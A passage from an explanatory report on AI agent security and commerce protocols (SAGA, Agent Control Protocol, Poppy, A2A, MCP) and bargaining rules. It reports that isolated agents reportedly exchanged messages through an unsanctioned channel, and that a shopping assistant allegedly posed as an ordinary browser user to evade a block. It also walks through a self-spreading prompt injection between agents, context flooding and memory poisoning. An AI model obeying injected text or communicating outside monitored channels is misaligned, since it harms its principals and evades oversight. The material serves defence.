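Bob can adjust the number of keys he allows Alice's agent, *k*, and the number of requests each token permits, *q*. Her agent can send at most *k × q* requests before he has to supply more keys, so five keys and 20 requests per token allow 100 requests. With a smaller *q*, Alice's agent has to return to the Provider more often, which takes time. But a smaller *q* also limits the damage if someone hijacks her agent, because once Bob removes it from his policy, it can use at most the rest of one token.

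Syros and colleagues tested the system on scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and writing a text together. They placed agents in different parts of the world and used several language models, some on the user's device and some in the cloud. They report minimal overhead and no effect on how well the agents completed their tasks. This is plausible because a language model usually needs seconds to write a reply, while a key exchange takes a small fraction of a second. But all three tasks are cooperative, so they show only that the controls don't hinder willing partners. The argument that the controls stop attackers relies on a separate security analysis.

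That analysis assumes that the Provider follows the protocol, though Syros and colleagues allow for it to watch who looks up whom. The Provider can then learn that Alice's agent contacted a divorce lawyer's agent, but not what the agents discussed, because their messages don't pass through it. Syros and colleagues also assume that no attacker can alter the registries.

These guarantees would not cover an attacker who took over the Provider. The Provider applies the contact policies by deciding who receives a one-time key, so the attacker could give Bob's keys to an agent Bob had excluded, or withhold keys and gradually cut agents off from one another as their tokens expired. Reading messages would be harder, because the secret keys stay with the users. To send Alice's agent to a false address, the attacker would have to get around Bob's signature on the real one. Still, one break-in would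 put every user's contact policy at risk, and a registry used by millions would be an attractive target.

SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public internet address, but it is meant for agents on personal devices, and most phones and home computers share an address with other devices. To run SAGA on those devices, an operator would have to add some kind of relay, which would have access to at least part of the traffic pattern that direct communication was supposed to hide.

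SAGA also can't protect Bob from a bad decision about whom to admit. The threat model includes attackers who talk users into adding a malicious agent to their policy, or who compromise a legitimate agent through a website or a tool. Once such an agent has a valid token, SAGA limits how often it can write to Bob's agent, but not what it writes.

### Judging an action by the ones before it

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) moves the decision from first contact to each action. When an agent asks a bank to make a transfer, for example, the system checks the agent's identity, then its permission for that kind of action, and then a risk score. It can admit the request, deny it or escalate it to a person. If it admits the request, it issues a single-use token and logs a signed record before the transfer takes place. A bank can check another bank's token using that bank's published key,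 without trusting its internal systems.

The risk score depends on both the current request and the agent's history, so it can reveal patterns that ordinary access rules miss because they evaluate each request separately. A $500 transfer may be harmless, but 500 of them in an hour may empty an account, and a rule based only on the amount will allow them all.

Fernandez tested this with 500 transfer requests that were each valid and carried the same moderate risk. A version of the system without memory approved all 500. The version with memory approved two, began to escalate after three actions and refused everything after eleven. This contrast follows from the set-up, since a system without memory can't react to repetition whatever its thresholds are. An ordinary rate limit also counts past requests and could have stopped the same stream, so the result supports using history in general more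 than this particular formula.

Memory can also lead a system to block legitimate actions. In an earlier version, an agent that carried out many harmless operations in one area raised its risk score everywhere, so the system could refuse an unrelated transfer. Fernandez corrected this by keeping separate counts for each combination of agent, type of action and resource.

Counting each agent separately favours anyone with many agents. In another of Fernandez's tests, each agent that acted on a shared resource received exactly two approvals before escalation, so *N* agents received 2*N*. Fernandez presents this as a success because the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But the reseller in the Sybil example, with 200 registered agents, would get 400 approvals, so this limit, too, works only if it applies per principal.

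An attacker who knows the scoring formula can also evade it by keeping every request just inside the rules. In Fernandez's simulation of this, the system had nothing to deny and so appeared to work perfectly. He proposes monitoring how often requests reach the boundary at all, and his monitor detected the change three batches before that rate fell to zero. The monitor can alert an operator that behaviour has shifted, but a person still has to find out whether the cause is an attack or better-behaved agents.

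When the history is in the computer's own memory, each decision takes less than a millionth of a second, and ten parallel processes together make about 920,000 decisions per second. When Fernandez added a five-millisecond delay to each look-up of the history, throughput dropped to 470 decisions per second. Companies sharing an agent's record would probably face delays at least that long, so a shared history would be much slower to use than a private one. All these figures come from Fernandez's own tests, and nobody has yet shown how many legitimate requests such a system would refuse in daily business.

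### The Personal Agent Protocol

Consumers' agents mostly get into company websites today by using the customer's login. According to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), the company is then likely to bear the cost of disputed orders. Blocking agents avoids this cost but may drive customers to a competitor that lets agents in.

In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI agents for customer service, announced a middle way, the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Its first partners included Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page, which lists posts by the company's co-founder, dates the announcement to 6 October, the first draft to 9 October and version 1.0 to 13 November. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, confirms that version 0.1 came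 out on 9 October.

A visit begins when the agent downloads a file called poppy.json from a fixed address on the company's website. The file describes how to sign in and which routes the company offers, which can be its normal web pages, an interface for software (an API) or a conversation with the company's own agent. According to The Paypers, the company chooses the route, so an airline could handle rebookings through an API and send complaints to its agent.

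The agent starts as a guest, which is enough to check whether a product is in stock or ask about returns. If the task involves an account, the user normally signs in on the company's own page, and the agent never handles the password. The user then decides whether the agent may only read the account or also change it. A question the agent asks as a guest and an order it changes after sign-in belong to the same session. Access lasts until the user or the company revokes it.

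The company can enforce these choices because its own servers check them. API calls carry a short-lived token, and an agent-controlled browser must prove which session it belongs to before the company shows it a page. According to Help Net Security, the session is useless without the agent's key. Agents don't need to register with each company in advance because their makers publish an identifying document online. As with a signed Agent Card, though, the company still needs its own grounds for trusting the publisher.

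The draft Personal Agent Protocol had two levels of account access, read-only and write. This is crude for a shop, where a customer might want an agent to exchange a jacket but not change the delivery address. Version 1.0 lets companies define separate permissions. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean review of the release, reproduces an example from the specification with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and addresses. Each permission can carry a label that warns the user if changes are irreversible.

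Park also checked the files that companies had published. Sierra had announced that every Shopify shop now provides the file automatically, but on 17 November the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury still followed version 0.4. An agent built only for the new version, 1.0, couldn't use them because the two versions are incompatible. Four files are a tiny sample, and the release was only days old, but they show that the number of shops with a poppy.json file is a poor measure of how many agents can enter.

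The early services differ in what they let agents do. Park reports that Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after they pass the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings but is still developing a complete purchase, and the lender Synchrony is only exploring what it might offer. Signed approvals and payments tied to a particular approval are still on the protocol's list of future features. A shop can therefore see that a customer gave an agent write access, but the protocol doesn't yet provide a signed statement that the customer approved a particular item at a particular price.

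The protocol does not force agents to use it. Companies may also let an agent sign in with the user's email and password, so some agents will still hold credentials that work outside the protocol. Whether agent makers choose declared access depends on what they gain from it. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst quoted in PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, expects most websites to block agents that browse like people, a method he describes as slow and fragile. If he is right, agent makers will choose declared access because it works better. If sites remain poor at detecting agents, an undeclared agent can do everything its user can do, including things the company may not permit a declared agent to do.

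### Whose permission counts

Amazon maintains that a customer's permission is not enough for an agent to enter. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity in a federal court in California over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that the assistant posed as an ordinary Chrome user, that Perplexity had evaded an earlier technical block, and that access against Amazon's express wishes broke computer fraud laws. Perplexity replied that the assistant acts for the customer with the customer's own permissions, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising.

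In March 2026 the court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The judge found that Comet probably had the customer's permission but not Amazon's authorisation. An appeals court suspended the order later that month without deciding the case itself.

Two older decisions by the same appeals court suggest that a site has a stronger legal right to exclude agents from accounts than from its public pages, which roughly matches the distinction between signed-in visitors and guests. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a company could no longer rely on users' permission to enter their accounts once Facebook had told it to stay out. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), it found that collecting profiles anyone could view without a password probably did not count as unauthorised access.

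Amazon made a similar argument against Meta. It blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its shop in September 2026. According to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves*, Amazon had asked Meta to leave its site out of Muse's shopping service, but Meta refused. Amazon wants outside agents to identify themselves and respect a retailer's decision not to take part. It also said Muse might capture customers' passwords. JPMorgan Chase blocked Muse and other outside agents from customer accounts in October.

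Meta disputes the point about passwords. Meta (2026) describes a dedicated cloud computer that stores login details and keeps them out of the agent's view, and says that Muse asks before it makes a purchase. Meta's position in *Introducing Muse* (2026) is that each person decides how much access the agent gets. The technical assurances answer only part of Amazon's complaint, because Amazon could accept them all and still object that nobody asked its permission.

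The case for admitting a customer's agent starts with the fact that the account and the money belong to the customer. Customers may already use an ad blocker, a screen reader or a human assistant without asking the retailer. If a retailer can exclude any software it dislikes, it can also exclude an agent that would find a lower price elsewhere. The customer might then have to use the retailer's own assistant, and the retailer has less incentive to recommend a competitor.

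Retailers can reply that an agent's mistakes cost them money too. An agent that orders the wrong size a thousand times creates a thousand returns, and its maker usually pays for none of them. Retailers also have to protect other customers from fraud, which is harder if they can't distinguish an authorised agent from a thief with a stolen password. One error in a popular agent can affect a million accounts at once, whereas a human assistant places only a few orders a day.

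The danger of fraud and the harm from errors support requiring agents to declare themselves and limiting what they can do. They are much weaker reasons to ban agents that already identify themselves and stay within limits. Customers can be free to choose an agent without the agent being allowed to pose as a person. Perplexity would have a stronger position if Comet announced itself, as would Amazon if it offered declared agents some form of access.

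Walmart admits agents under conditions it sets. Digiday reports that Walmart prepared a connector through which Muse can search for products, fill a basket and, with the customer's permission, place an order. Muse can learn a customer's usual brand of milk without receiving the full purchase history. Walmart has also begun giving each agent its own profile within the customer's account, which separates the agent's purchases from the customer's. The customer can approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and can switch off the agent's access at any time.

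Such a gateway identifies agents, but the retailer alone decides which ones to admit. Walmart could favour one agent maker, or design the connector to make comparison with other shops difficult. One way to restrict that power comes from European payments law, which requires banks to give licensed payment and account services access to a customer's account if the customer agrees. Those services must identify themselves to the bank. A similar rule for shopping agents would let customers use an agent even if the retailer objected, but someone would have to run the licensing system, and small developers would have to pay for it.

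## The protocols agents use to exchange tasks and messages

Once the supplier has admitted the procurement agent, the two agents need an agreed way to request work, report progress and hand over results. Google published A2A for this purpose in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Ghumare counts more than 150 supporting organisations, though a company can announce its support without running any agents.

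Under A2A, the buyer can't see the sales agent's model, memory, tools or plan, so the protocol standardises only what passes between the two companies: Agent Cards, messages, tasks and the results of tasks, which A2A calls artifacts.

### An order for servers in A2A

Suppose the procurement agent wants a quote for 12 servers. The exchange runs as follows:

1. **Read the card.** The agent downloads the supplier's Agent Card from a fixed path on the supplier's website. The card lists the sales agent's connection points in order of preference, and the procurement agent uses the first one it supports.
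2. **Send a message.** A message consists of parts, each of which is text, a file, a link or structured data. The agent might explain in plain English what the servers are for and add a data part with the quantity and delivery date.
3. **Receive a task.** The sales agent can answer a simple question, such as whether a model is in stock, with a single message. For longer work it opens a task and returns its ID. A separate context ID links related tasks, such as a quote and the order that follows it.
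4. **Follow the task's state.** The task begins as "submitted" and moves to "working". It pauses if the sales agent needs information or an authorisation, and it ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The procurement agent can ask for the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier a web address to send them to.
5. **Collect the result.** The sales agent attaches the quote to the task as an artifact. This can hold a document for the buyer's staff and the same figures as structured data for its software.

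Neither agent can reopen a task that has ended. If the buyer wants 14 servers after all, its next message starts a new task in the same context.

The buyer learns only what the sales agent reports. A "working" status may mean the agent is checking stock or stuck in a loop. A "completed" status means the agent has marked its work as finished, which doesn't guarantee that the quote is correct or create a contract.

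Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent asked to cancel a task must try to do so, but it may not succeed because the task may already be complete. If the buyer in the server case had noticed its mistaken $20,000 limit and sent a cancellation, the sale might still have gone through first.

A2A also leaves the content of the work largely undefined. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data fields, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". A card can advertise server sales without specifying whether they include installation or returns, so the buyer's model has to infer this from the description.

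AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that the sender of an A2A message cannot state which skill it is invoking, so the receiving agent infers this from the content. In a negotiation, "we can do 12 at $1,400 each" could be a firm offer or a rough indication, and A2A has no standard label to show which.

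### Paused for authorisation

Suppose the supplier requires proof that a person has approved any order above $10,000. When the procurement agent orders servers for $16,800, the sales agent moves the task into the AUTH_REQUIRED state and explains in the status message what it needs. If the procurement agent is itself working on a task for another of the buyer's agents, it can put its own task into the same state, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

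The AUTH_REQUIRED state means that a credential or an approval is missing. The sales agent must still obtain one and check it before taking the order. The current draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how the buyer can revoke it. It leaves those details to whoever built the agent, the issuer of the credential, or an extension (an add-on that both agents support).

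Under the draft, an approval obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. If the buyer's manager approves the servers and the sales agent then adds $3,000 for installation, the agent can't assume that the manager agreed to the extra charge. However, the draft allows an implementation, an issuer or an extension to set a different rule, so two companies can both follow A2A and still disagree about what the manager approved.

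Approvals are also hard to make precise enough for software to enforce. AGNTCY argues that the manager should see both the original objective and the specific action that needs approval. Software can later compare an order with the approved action, but not with an objective such as "get the new office ready", because that is free text. The project therefore proposes a signed, short-lived object that names the agent, the task, the permitted action and the resource. Its identity service doesn't issue such an object yet.

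A companion proposal would let a sender declare in each message which operation it wants, so the receiver could reject an order labeled "request a quote". Such a declaration is safe only if it can narrow the sender's existing rights and never widen them. Otherwise, an agent could obtain a permission by claiming it.

A2A recommends sending the credential outside the chain of agents so that they can't all read it. But documentation from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting company systems, describes a gateway that requests authorisation when a token is missing and accepts the token inside an ordinary A2A message. This does little harm when the gateway is the only recipient, but in a longer chain it exposes the token to the other agents, which A2A's recommendation is meant to prevent.

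### MCP for tools, A2A for other agents

The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using A2A alongside MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In the server purchase, the sales agent might negotiate with the buyer over A2A and look up stock in the supplier's database over MCP, and the buyer would see only the negotiation.

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), an Internet-Draft that has since expired, describes several ways for one agent to bring in another. For example, an agent can hand its user over completely, hold a three-way conversation, or consult the other agent in a "sidebar" that the user never sees. A procurement agent's negotiation is normally a sidebar, so the buyer's staff find out what was discussed only if their agent reports it or someone reads the log.

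The protocol affects how precisely an access rule can work. An MCP request names the tool the agent wants to use, so a rule can allow "read catalogue" and block "place order". An A2A message may contain either request in free text, which software at the company's boundary would have to interpret before it could apply the rule. Free text also lets the agents discuss things no one has built a tool for, such as a discount in return for a later delivery date.

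MCP and A2A overlap more now that MCP has its own extension for long-running tasks. According to the security company Mindgard, a proposal for that extension included a sentence requiring servers to check on every request whether the client may access the task, but the specification published on 28 July 2026 omits it. A2A does require such checks. A company that moves a long-running job from A2A to MCP should therefore confirm that its server makes them, because otherwise a client that learns a task's ID might be able to read someone else's order.

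Labelling messages by type is older than language models. In the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, developed an agent language in which each message was labelled as a request, a proposal, an acceptance or one of several other acts. FIPA defined these acts by what the sender believed and intended, which made the language hard to enforce between companies because no outsider can inspect the beliefs of another firm's program.

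Kang and Diponegoro (2026) write in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* that IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) inherited part of this approach. They describe messages with types such as propose, accept, reject and counter. They also cover the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents without a central registry, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registries of agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain.

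### Six tests of governance

Kang and Diponegoro asked whether these five protocols could support a community of agents that makes decisions together. They derived six requirements from political theory, parliamentary procedure, research on multi-agent systems and corporate standards:

- **Membership:** rules for admitting and removing participants and assigning their roles.
- **Deliberation:** a structured way to make, challenge and answer arguments.
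- **Voting:** a procedure for combining preferences, with a quorum and rounds.
- **Dissent:** a guarantee that minority views stay in the record of a decision.
- **Human escalation:** conditions and mechanisms for passing a decision to a person.
- **Audit:** a tamper-evident record from which an outsider can replay the decision.

A protocol received two points for each requirement its specification fully met, one for each it partly met and none for each it did not address. The highest possible score was 12.

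| Protocol | Main purpose | Requirements partly met | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks to other agents | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Identity, reputation and validation | Membership, audit | 2 |

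No protocol fully met any requirement. A2A received its point because agents can publish their cards in a directory, but it has no procedure for admitting an agent to a group or expelling it. ERC-8004 received a point for audit because a blockchain makes later changes detectable, although its entries aren't designed for reconstructing a decision. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance is a missing layer above today's protocols. A2A's extensions could in principle supply it, they add, but they found none that does.

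The low scores partly reflect the kind of interaction they had in mind. In their main example, five agents of one enterprise decide whether a system design meets compliance requirements. One agent challenges a claim, all five cast sealed votes, and the record preserves the losing agent's objection. A buyer and a supplier don't decide this way, since either can refuse the deal and no majority can impose a price. A rejected offer may matter in a later dispute, but a complete message record would preserve it without any special provision for dissent.

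Voting matters when the members of a marketplace change its rules, but the companies can send people to a meeting for that, so they don't need a message format that lets their purchasing agents vote. It therefore makes sense to leave out voting and dissent when scoring protocols for commercial negotiation. The maximum score then falls to 8 and the best protocols still score 2. The overall finding holds, but it now rests on requirements that rivals plainly need, such as a way to expel a fraudulent agent and a reliable record.

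The rating for deliberation also undervalues bargaining. ACP received only partial credit because its proposals and counterproposals pass between two parties with opposed interests, whereas the criterion was a group reasoning towards a shared view. A purchase requires that two-sided exchange. But this point may have little practical use, because ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, ten months before the analysis treated it as a separate protocol.

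A2A's zero for human escalation is harder to defend, because an agent in the AUTH_REQUIRED state stops work to wait for an approval and can pass the request up a chain to a person. The explanation for the rating is that A2A has no mechanism for escalating to human authority, but that explanation doesn't mention AUTH_REQUIRED. The requirement also includes the conditions under which an agent must escalate, and A2A doesn't define those. The protocol doesn't require a sales agent to pause at $10,000, for example, and an upstream agent with the right credential may settle the request before any person sees it.

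The study's definition gives a partial rating to a protocol that meets part of a requirement. Applying that definition to A2A would raise its score to 2 out of 12. The claim that all five protocols lack human escalation would then be false, but the findings on voting and dissent would stand. Even with this correction, a buyer would have to specify which purchases need a person's approval and enforce that rule outside the protocol.

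### One field, two meanings

A message can follow every rule of the protocol and still cause a loss. Suppose the marketplace requires all orders to follow a schema, a fixed list of fields and the kind of value each may hold. The procurement agent sends an order with "20 November" in the "deadline" field and "yes" in the "authorised" field. The order passes because both values have the right form.

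If one company reads "deadline" as the arrival date and the other as the dispatch date, as described earlier, a four-day delivery can make the servers four days late. A mismatch over "authorised" can do more damage. The buyer's software may set this field to "yes" because the agent has permission to negotiate, while the supplier's software treats "yes" as permission to charge the buyer's account. The supplier then ships and invoices servers that nobody at the buyer has agreed to purchase.

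Reid and colleagues describe this as a silent failure, because neither agent has an error to report. They also cite a warning from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that an adversary can exploit such differences. For example, a supplier that notices the ambiguity could leave it in place and insist on its own reading whenever that is more profitable.

The companies can agree on definitions in advance, test their agents together, and state in the contract whose interpretation prevails in a dispute. They can also choose clearer fields, such as "arrives by" instead of "deadline". This takes work for every term, which may be worthwhile in a long-term supply relationship but usually isn't for a single purchase from an unknown seller. Without shared definitions, the agents can ask each other what a term means. Language models are good at this when they notice the ambiguity, but neither agent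 has a reason to ask about "deadline" if the word seems clear to both.

### Falling back to a weaker format

Agents also have to agree on which version of the protocol to use, and a careless or dishonest counterparty can weaken the rules by using an older one. A sample card from A2A's Python toolkit offers every connection in both version 1.0 and the older 0.3, and a request that doesn't specify a version counts as 0.3. Ghumare explains that servers on the old version accepted combinations of messages that the new one rejects, such as a direct reply in the middle of a task.

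A buyer whose software checks only the original quote in the task could miss a revised price that a sales agent sends in such a stray reply. Ghumare presents support for the old version as an aid to migration and doesn't report any attack that uses it. But the designers of internet encryption have dealt for decades with similar "downgrade" attacks, in which one party claims to support only an old, weak method.

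A message's content can also lose its structure. Each agent declares which types of content it accepts. If a sales agent accepts only text, the procurement agent has to write its quantities and dates as prose, which can't be checked against a schema.

The buyer can protect itself by having its software refuse any connection below version 1.0 and any order without structured terms. An A2A card can also mark an extension as required, so that a client must comply with it to use the agent. Such requirements leave fewer partners to choose from. For example, the JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification, and a strict minimum would have excluded every supplier that was waiting for it.

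### Instructions that spread between agents

Prompt injection is a more direct way to do harm with a permitted message. The text that an agent receives enters its model's input alongside the instructions from its principal, and the model has no dependable way to keep the two apart. When agents pass text to one another, an injection can spread:

1. An attacker hides an instruction in a product description, telling any agent that reads it to recommend the product and copy the instruction into its report.
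2. A market-research agent reads the description and follows the instruction.
3. Its report reaches the procurement agent as the result of a properly completed task.
4. The procurement agent follows the instruction and passes it on to a supplier's agent in its next message.

Authentication doesn't stop this process, since every message after the first step comes from a real agent acting for a real company. Reid and colleagues report that Lee and Tiwari named the pattern "prompt infection" in 2024, and that later work has suggested an infection might rewrite itself at each step. A filter that searches for the original wording would then miss the copies. Each company may notice only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to an outside service, and can't see the route the infection took.

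The count of 506 injection attempts on Moltbook comes from a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam. Reid and colleagues report that 60 of them were copies of a single actor's post, which addressed "AI agents reading this" and contained calls to the platform's API. A separate disclosure revealed that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so someone could insert an attack into a post after it had passed a safety check.

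The count shows that people try this on a platform where agents read one another's posts. It doesn't measure how many agents obeyed, and the 60 duplicates suggest that a few persistent actors can account for much of the total. Moltbook is also open to almost anyone, so a marketplace that admits only verified companies should see fewer attempts, although one compromised member could reach all the others.

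An attacker can sometimes manipulate an agent without a hidden instruction. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, describe "context flooding", in which the attacker keeps up a harmless conversation until the agent's original rules no longer fit in the text its model can process at once. A negotiation that lasts days gives a counterparty plenty of opportunity to do this. Wibowo and Polyzos also warn that an agent with long-term memory may store a planted falsehood and act on it weeks later, in a deal with someone else.

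### The price of defences

One response is to allow only fixed fields. If a message can contain only a product number, a quantity, a price and a date, no field can hold an injected sentence. But the supplier can't offer refurbished servers with a longer warranty unless someone has provided fields for that. Designers often add a free-text field for such cases, which brings back the risk of injection.

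Another approach is to keep the text but try to make the model treat it as data. A developer can put markers around everything that comes from outside, train the model to ignore instructions between them, or add a filter that looks for injections. These methods require few resources and barely restrict the agent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences, including several of this kind. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of these defences, so a good result against a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand someone who studies it.

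*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a stricter design that enforces the separation in software. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values such as a price or an address, but has no access to tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a set of rules before every action. For instance, it could refuse to send a payment to an account whose number appeared in a supplier's message.

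On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss for protection that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. The guarantees only cover what the agent does with information, so a supplier can still give it a false price.

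CaMeL's design would probably be a bigger handicap in a negotiation than in AgentDojo's tasks, because CaMeL writes its plan before it reads the other side's text. The plan can contain branches, such as accepting any price below $1,500 and otherwise asking for a discount, but it can't include an idea that only the supplier thought of. AgentDojo's tasks mostly have an agent carry out one user's wishes, and they don't test what a buyer loses when its agent can't respond to an unexpected proposal.

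Tracking where data came from is also harder across company boundaries. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each piece of information when it enters the system and passing the label on with every handover, which would help to find the source of an infection. Between companies, the buyer has to rely on labels that the supplier's system applied. Summaries also make labelling harder. If an agent condenses nine trusted documents and one web page into a paragraph, the cautious choice is to label the whole paragraph untrusted. After a few such steps almost everything is labelled untrusted, and the agent either needs approval for each action or starts to ignore the labels.

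Some prompt injections will succeed, and minimal permissions limit the damage they can do. For example, a company can have one agent read product pages and a separate agent, which never sees those pages, make the purchases. An attacker who controls the first agent can then distort its report but can't spend the company's money directly. The company loses the convenience of a single agent that researches, negotiates and pays, and people have to handle more of the cases that fall between the two agents' roles.

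An agent without permissions can also paraphrase incoming text before another agent reads it, which may remove the exact wording that an attack depends on. But paraphrasing commercial terms is risky because it can change their meaning. For example, rewriting "we expect to deliver by Friday" as "delivery by Friday" turns the supplier's estimate into a commitment.

These drawbacks suggest splitting a negotiation into two parts. The agents could discuss options in free text through a model that has no authority, then enter the final price, quantity and delivery date in fixed fields that ordinary software checks against the buyer's limits. A supplier could still talk the agent into a poor choice, but it couldn't raise the spending limit that way. Reid and colleagues also advise companies to test the agents together, with one deliberately compromised, because testing a single agent can't reliably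 show how an infection would spread.

### Messages outside the protocol

A protocol's schemas, labels and approval requests affect only the messages that pass through systems that apply them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel in July. A better version of A2A wouldn't have changed what agents could write outside the protocol.

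In business, the other channel may be as ordinary as a shared document, where two agents with editing access can leave each other notes, or a public web page, where an agent with a browser can post a comment. The buyer's A2A log would then record all the A2A traffic accurately but omit the part of the conversation that explained the deal.

To make the protocol unavoidable, the buyer has to block agents from communicating any other way at the network level. Reid and colleagues recommend restricting agents to monitored channels with a list of permitted destinations. This works well for an agent that orders from five known suppliers, but one that has to find new suppliers needs access to the web. Each site where it can post text, fill in a form or upload a file is then a possible channel that A2A's rules don't cover.

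## Bargaining rules and how AI agents behave under them

A2A lets a supplier's agent offer 12 servers at $1,400 each, but it doesn't determine who bids first, how the other side may answer or when the negotiation has to end. A bargaining rule settles these points. The same two agents with the same limits can reach different prices under different rules, because the rule affects how much each side learns about the other and gains by exaggerating.

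### Four ways to reach a price

Economists and computer scientists developed the main bargaining rules decades before language models. The Contract Net, which the computer scientist R. G. Smith published in 1980, is a call for bids. For example, a procurement agent announces that it needs 12 servers by a certain date, suppliers' agents send bids, and the procurement agent awards the order to the bidder it prefers. Competition between suppliers keeps the price down, so the method is weak when only one supplier can deliver.

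With alternating offers, one agent proposes a deal and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how the two sides' patience determines their shares of the gains from a deal if both know how large those gains are. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by *δ₁* for the agent that proposes first and by *δ₂* for its counterparty. The first proposer then receives a share of (1 − *δ₂*)/(1 − *δ₁δ₂*). If both factors are 0.9, that is 53% of the gains. If the counterparty is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the first proposer gets 71%.

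Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described step-by-step concession in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). Both agents make proposals at the same time. If neither accepts the other's, each must either repeat its own proposal or offer more. The talks fail if both repeat. The agent that would lose more from a breakdown should concede. For example, a buyer that values a server at $1,600 offers $1,340, while a supplier whose cost is $1,300 asks for $1,540. By accepting the other's terms, the buyer would give up $200 of the $260 it hopes to gain (77%), and the supplier $200 of $240 (83%). The buyer would give up a smaller share, so it has more to lose from a breakdown and concedes. This calculation assumes that both agents know each other's gains, and a supplier can avoid conceding by overstating its cost.

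Sealed bids keep those figures private. Each agent sends a price to a neutral program, which announces a deal if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, often at the midpoint of the two. If the bid is too low, neither agent learns the other's number. Cognizant demonstrated an arrangement that uses a neutral program in November 2026, but the company promotes the method, so its demonstration is little evidence of how well the method works.

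### Worthwhile deals that fail under any rule

Agents may still bid dishonestly when bids are sealed. A buyer willing to pay $1,600 has a reason to bid less, because its bid helps set the price, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than its cost. If this pushes the bid below the asking price, the program finds no deal, even though one would have benefited both.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining rule can fully remove this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows only its own value for the item, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Both care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no rule can guarantee all of the following:

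- **Self-interest:** each side uses the strategy that is best for it, given what it expects from the other.
- **Voluntary participation:** neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- **No subsidy:** the seller receives what the buyer pays, and no outsider adds money.
- **Efficiency:** the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* can each be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and any deal takes place at the price halfway between the bid and the ask. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found that when the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

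The buyer's formula comes from weighing the benefit of a slightly higher bid against its cost. A seller who follows the formula asks for something between 1/4 and 11/12, with every price equally likely. If the buyer raises its bid *b* by a tiny amount, it closes a few extra deals, each worth *v* − *b*. But it also pays half of the increase on every deal it would have closed anyway, and the number of those deals is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The benefit and the cost balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula follows the same way.

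A trade happens only if the bid is at least as high as the ask, which under these formulas requires *v* ≥ *c* + 1/4. Suppose the item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.45. The buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.55, so the deal fails even though it would have created a gain of 0.15.

Averaged over all possible values, the two sides together gain 9/64 (about 0.141). They would gain 1/6 (about 0.167) if every worthwhile deal went through, so exaggeration reduces their gain by roughly 16%. Almost half of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary rule without a subsidy produces a higher average gain in this example. A fixed price of 1/2, which either side can reject, removes any reason to exaggerate but lowers the average gain to 1/8.

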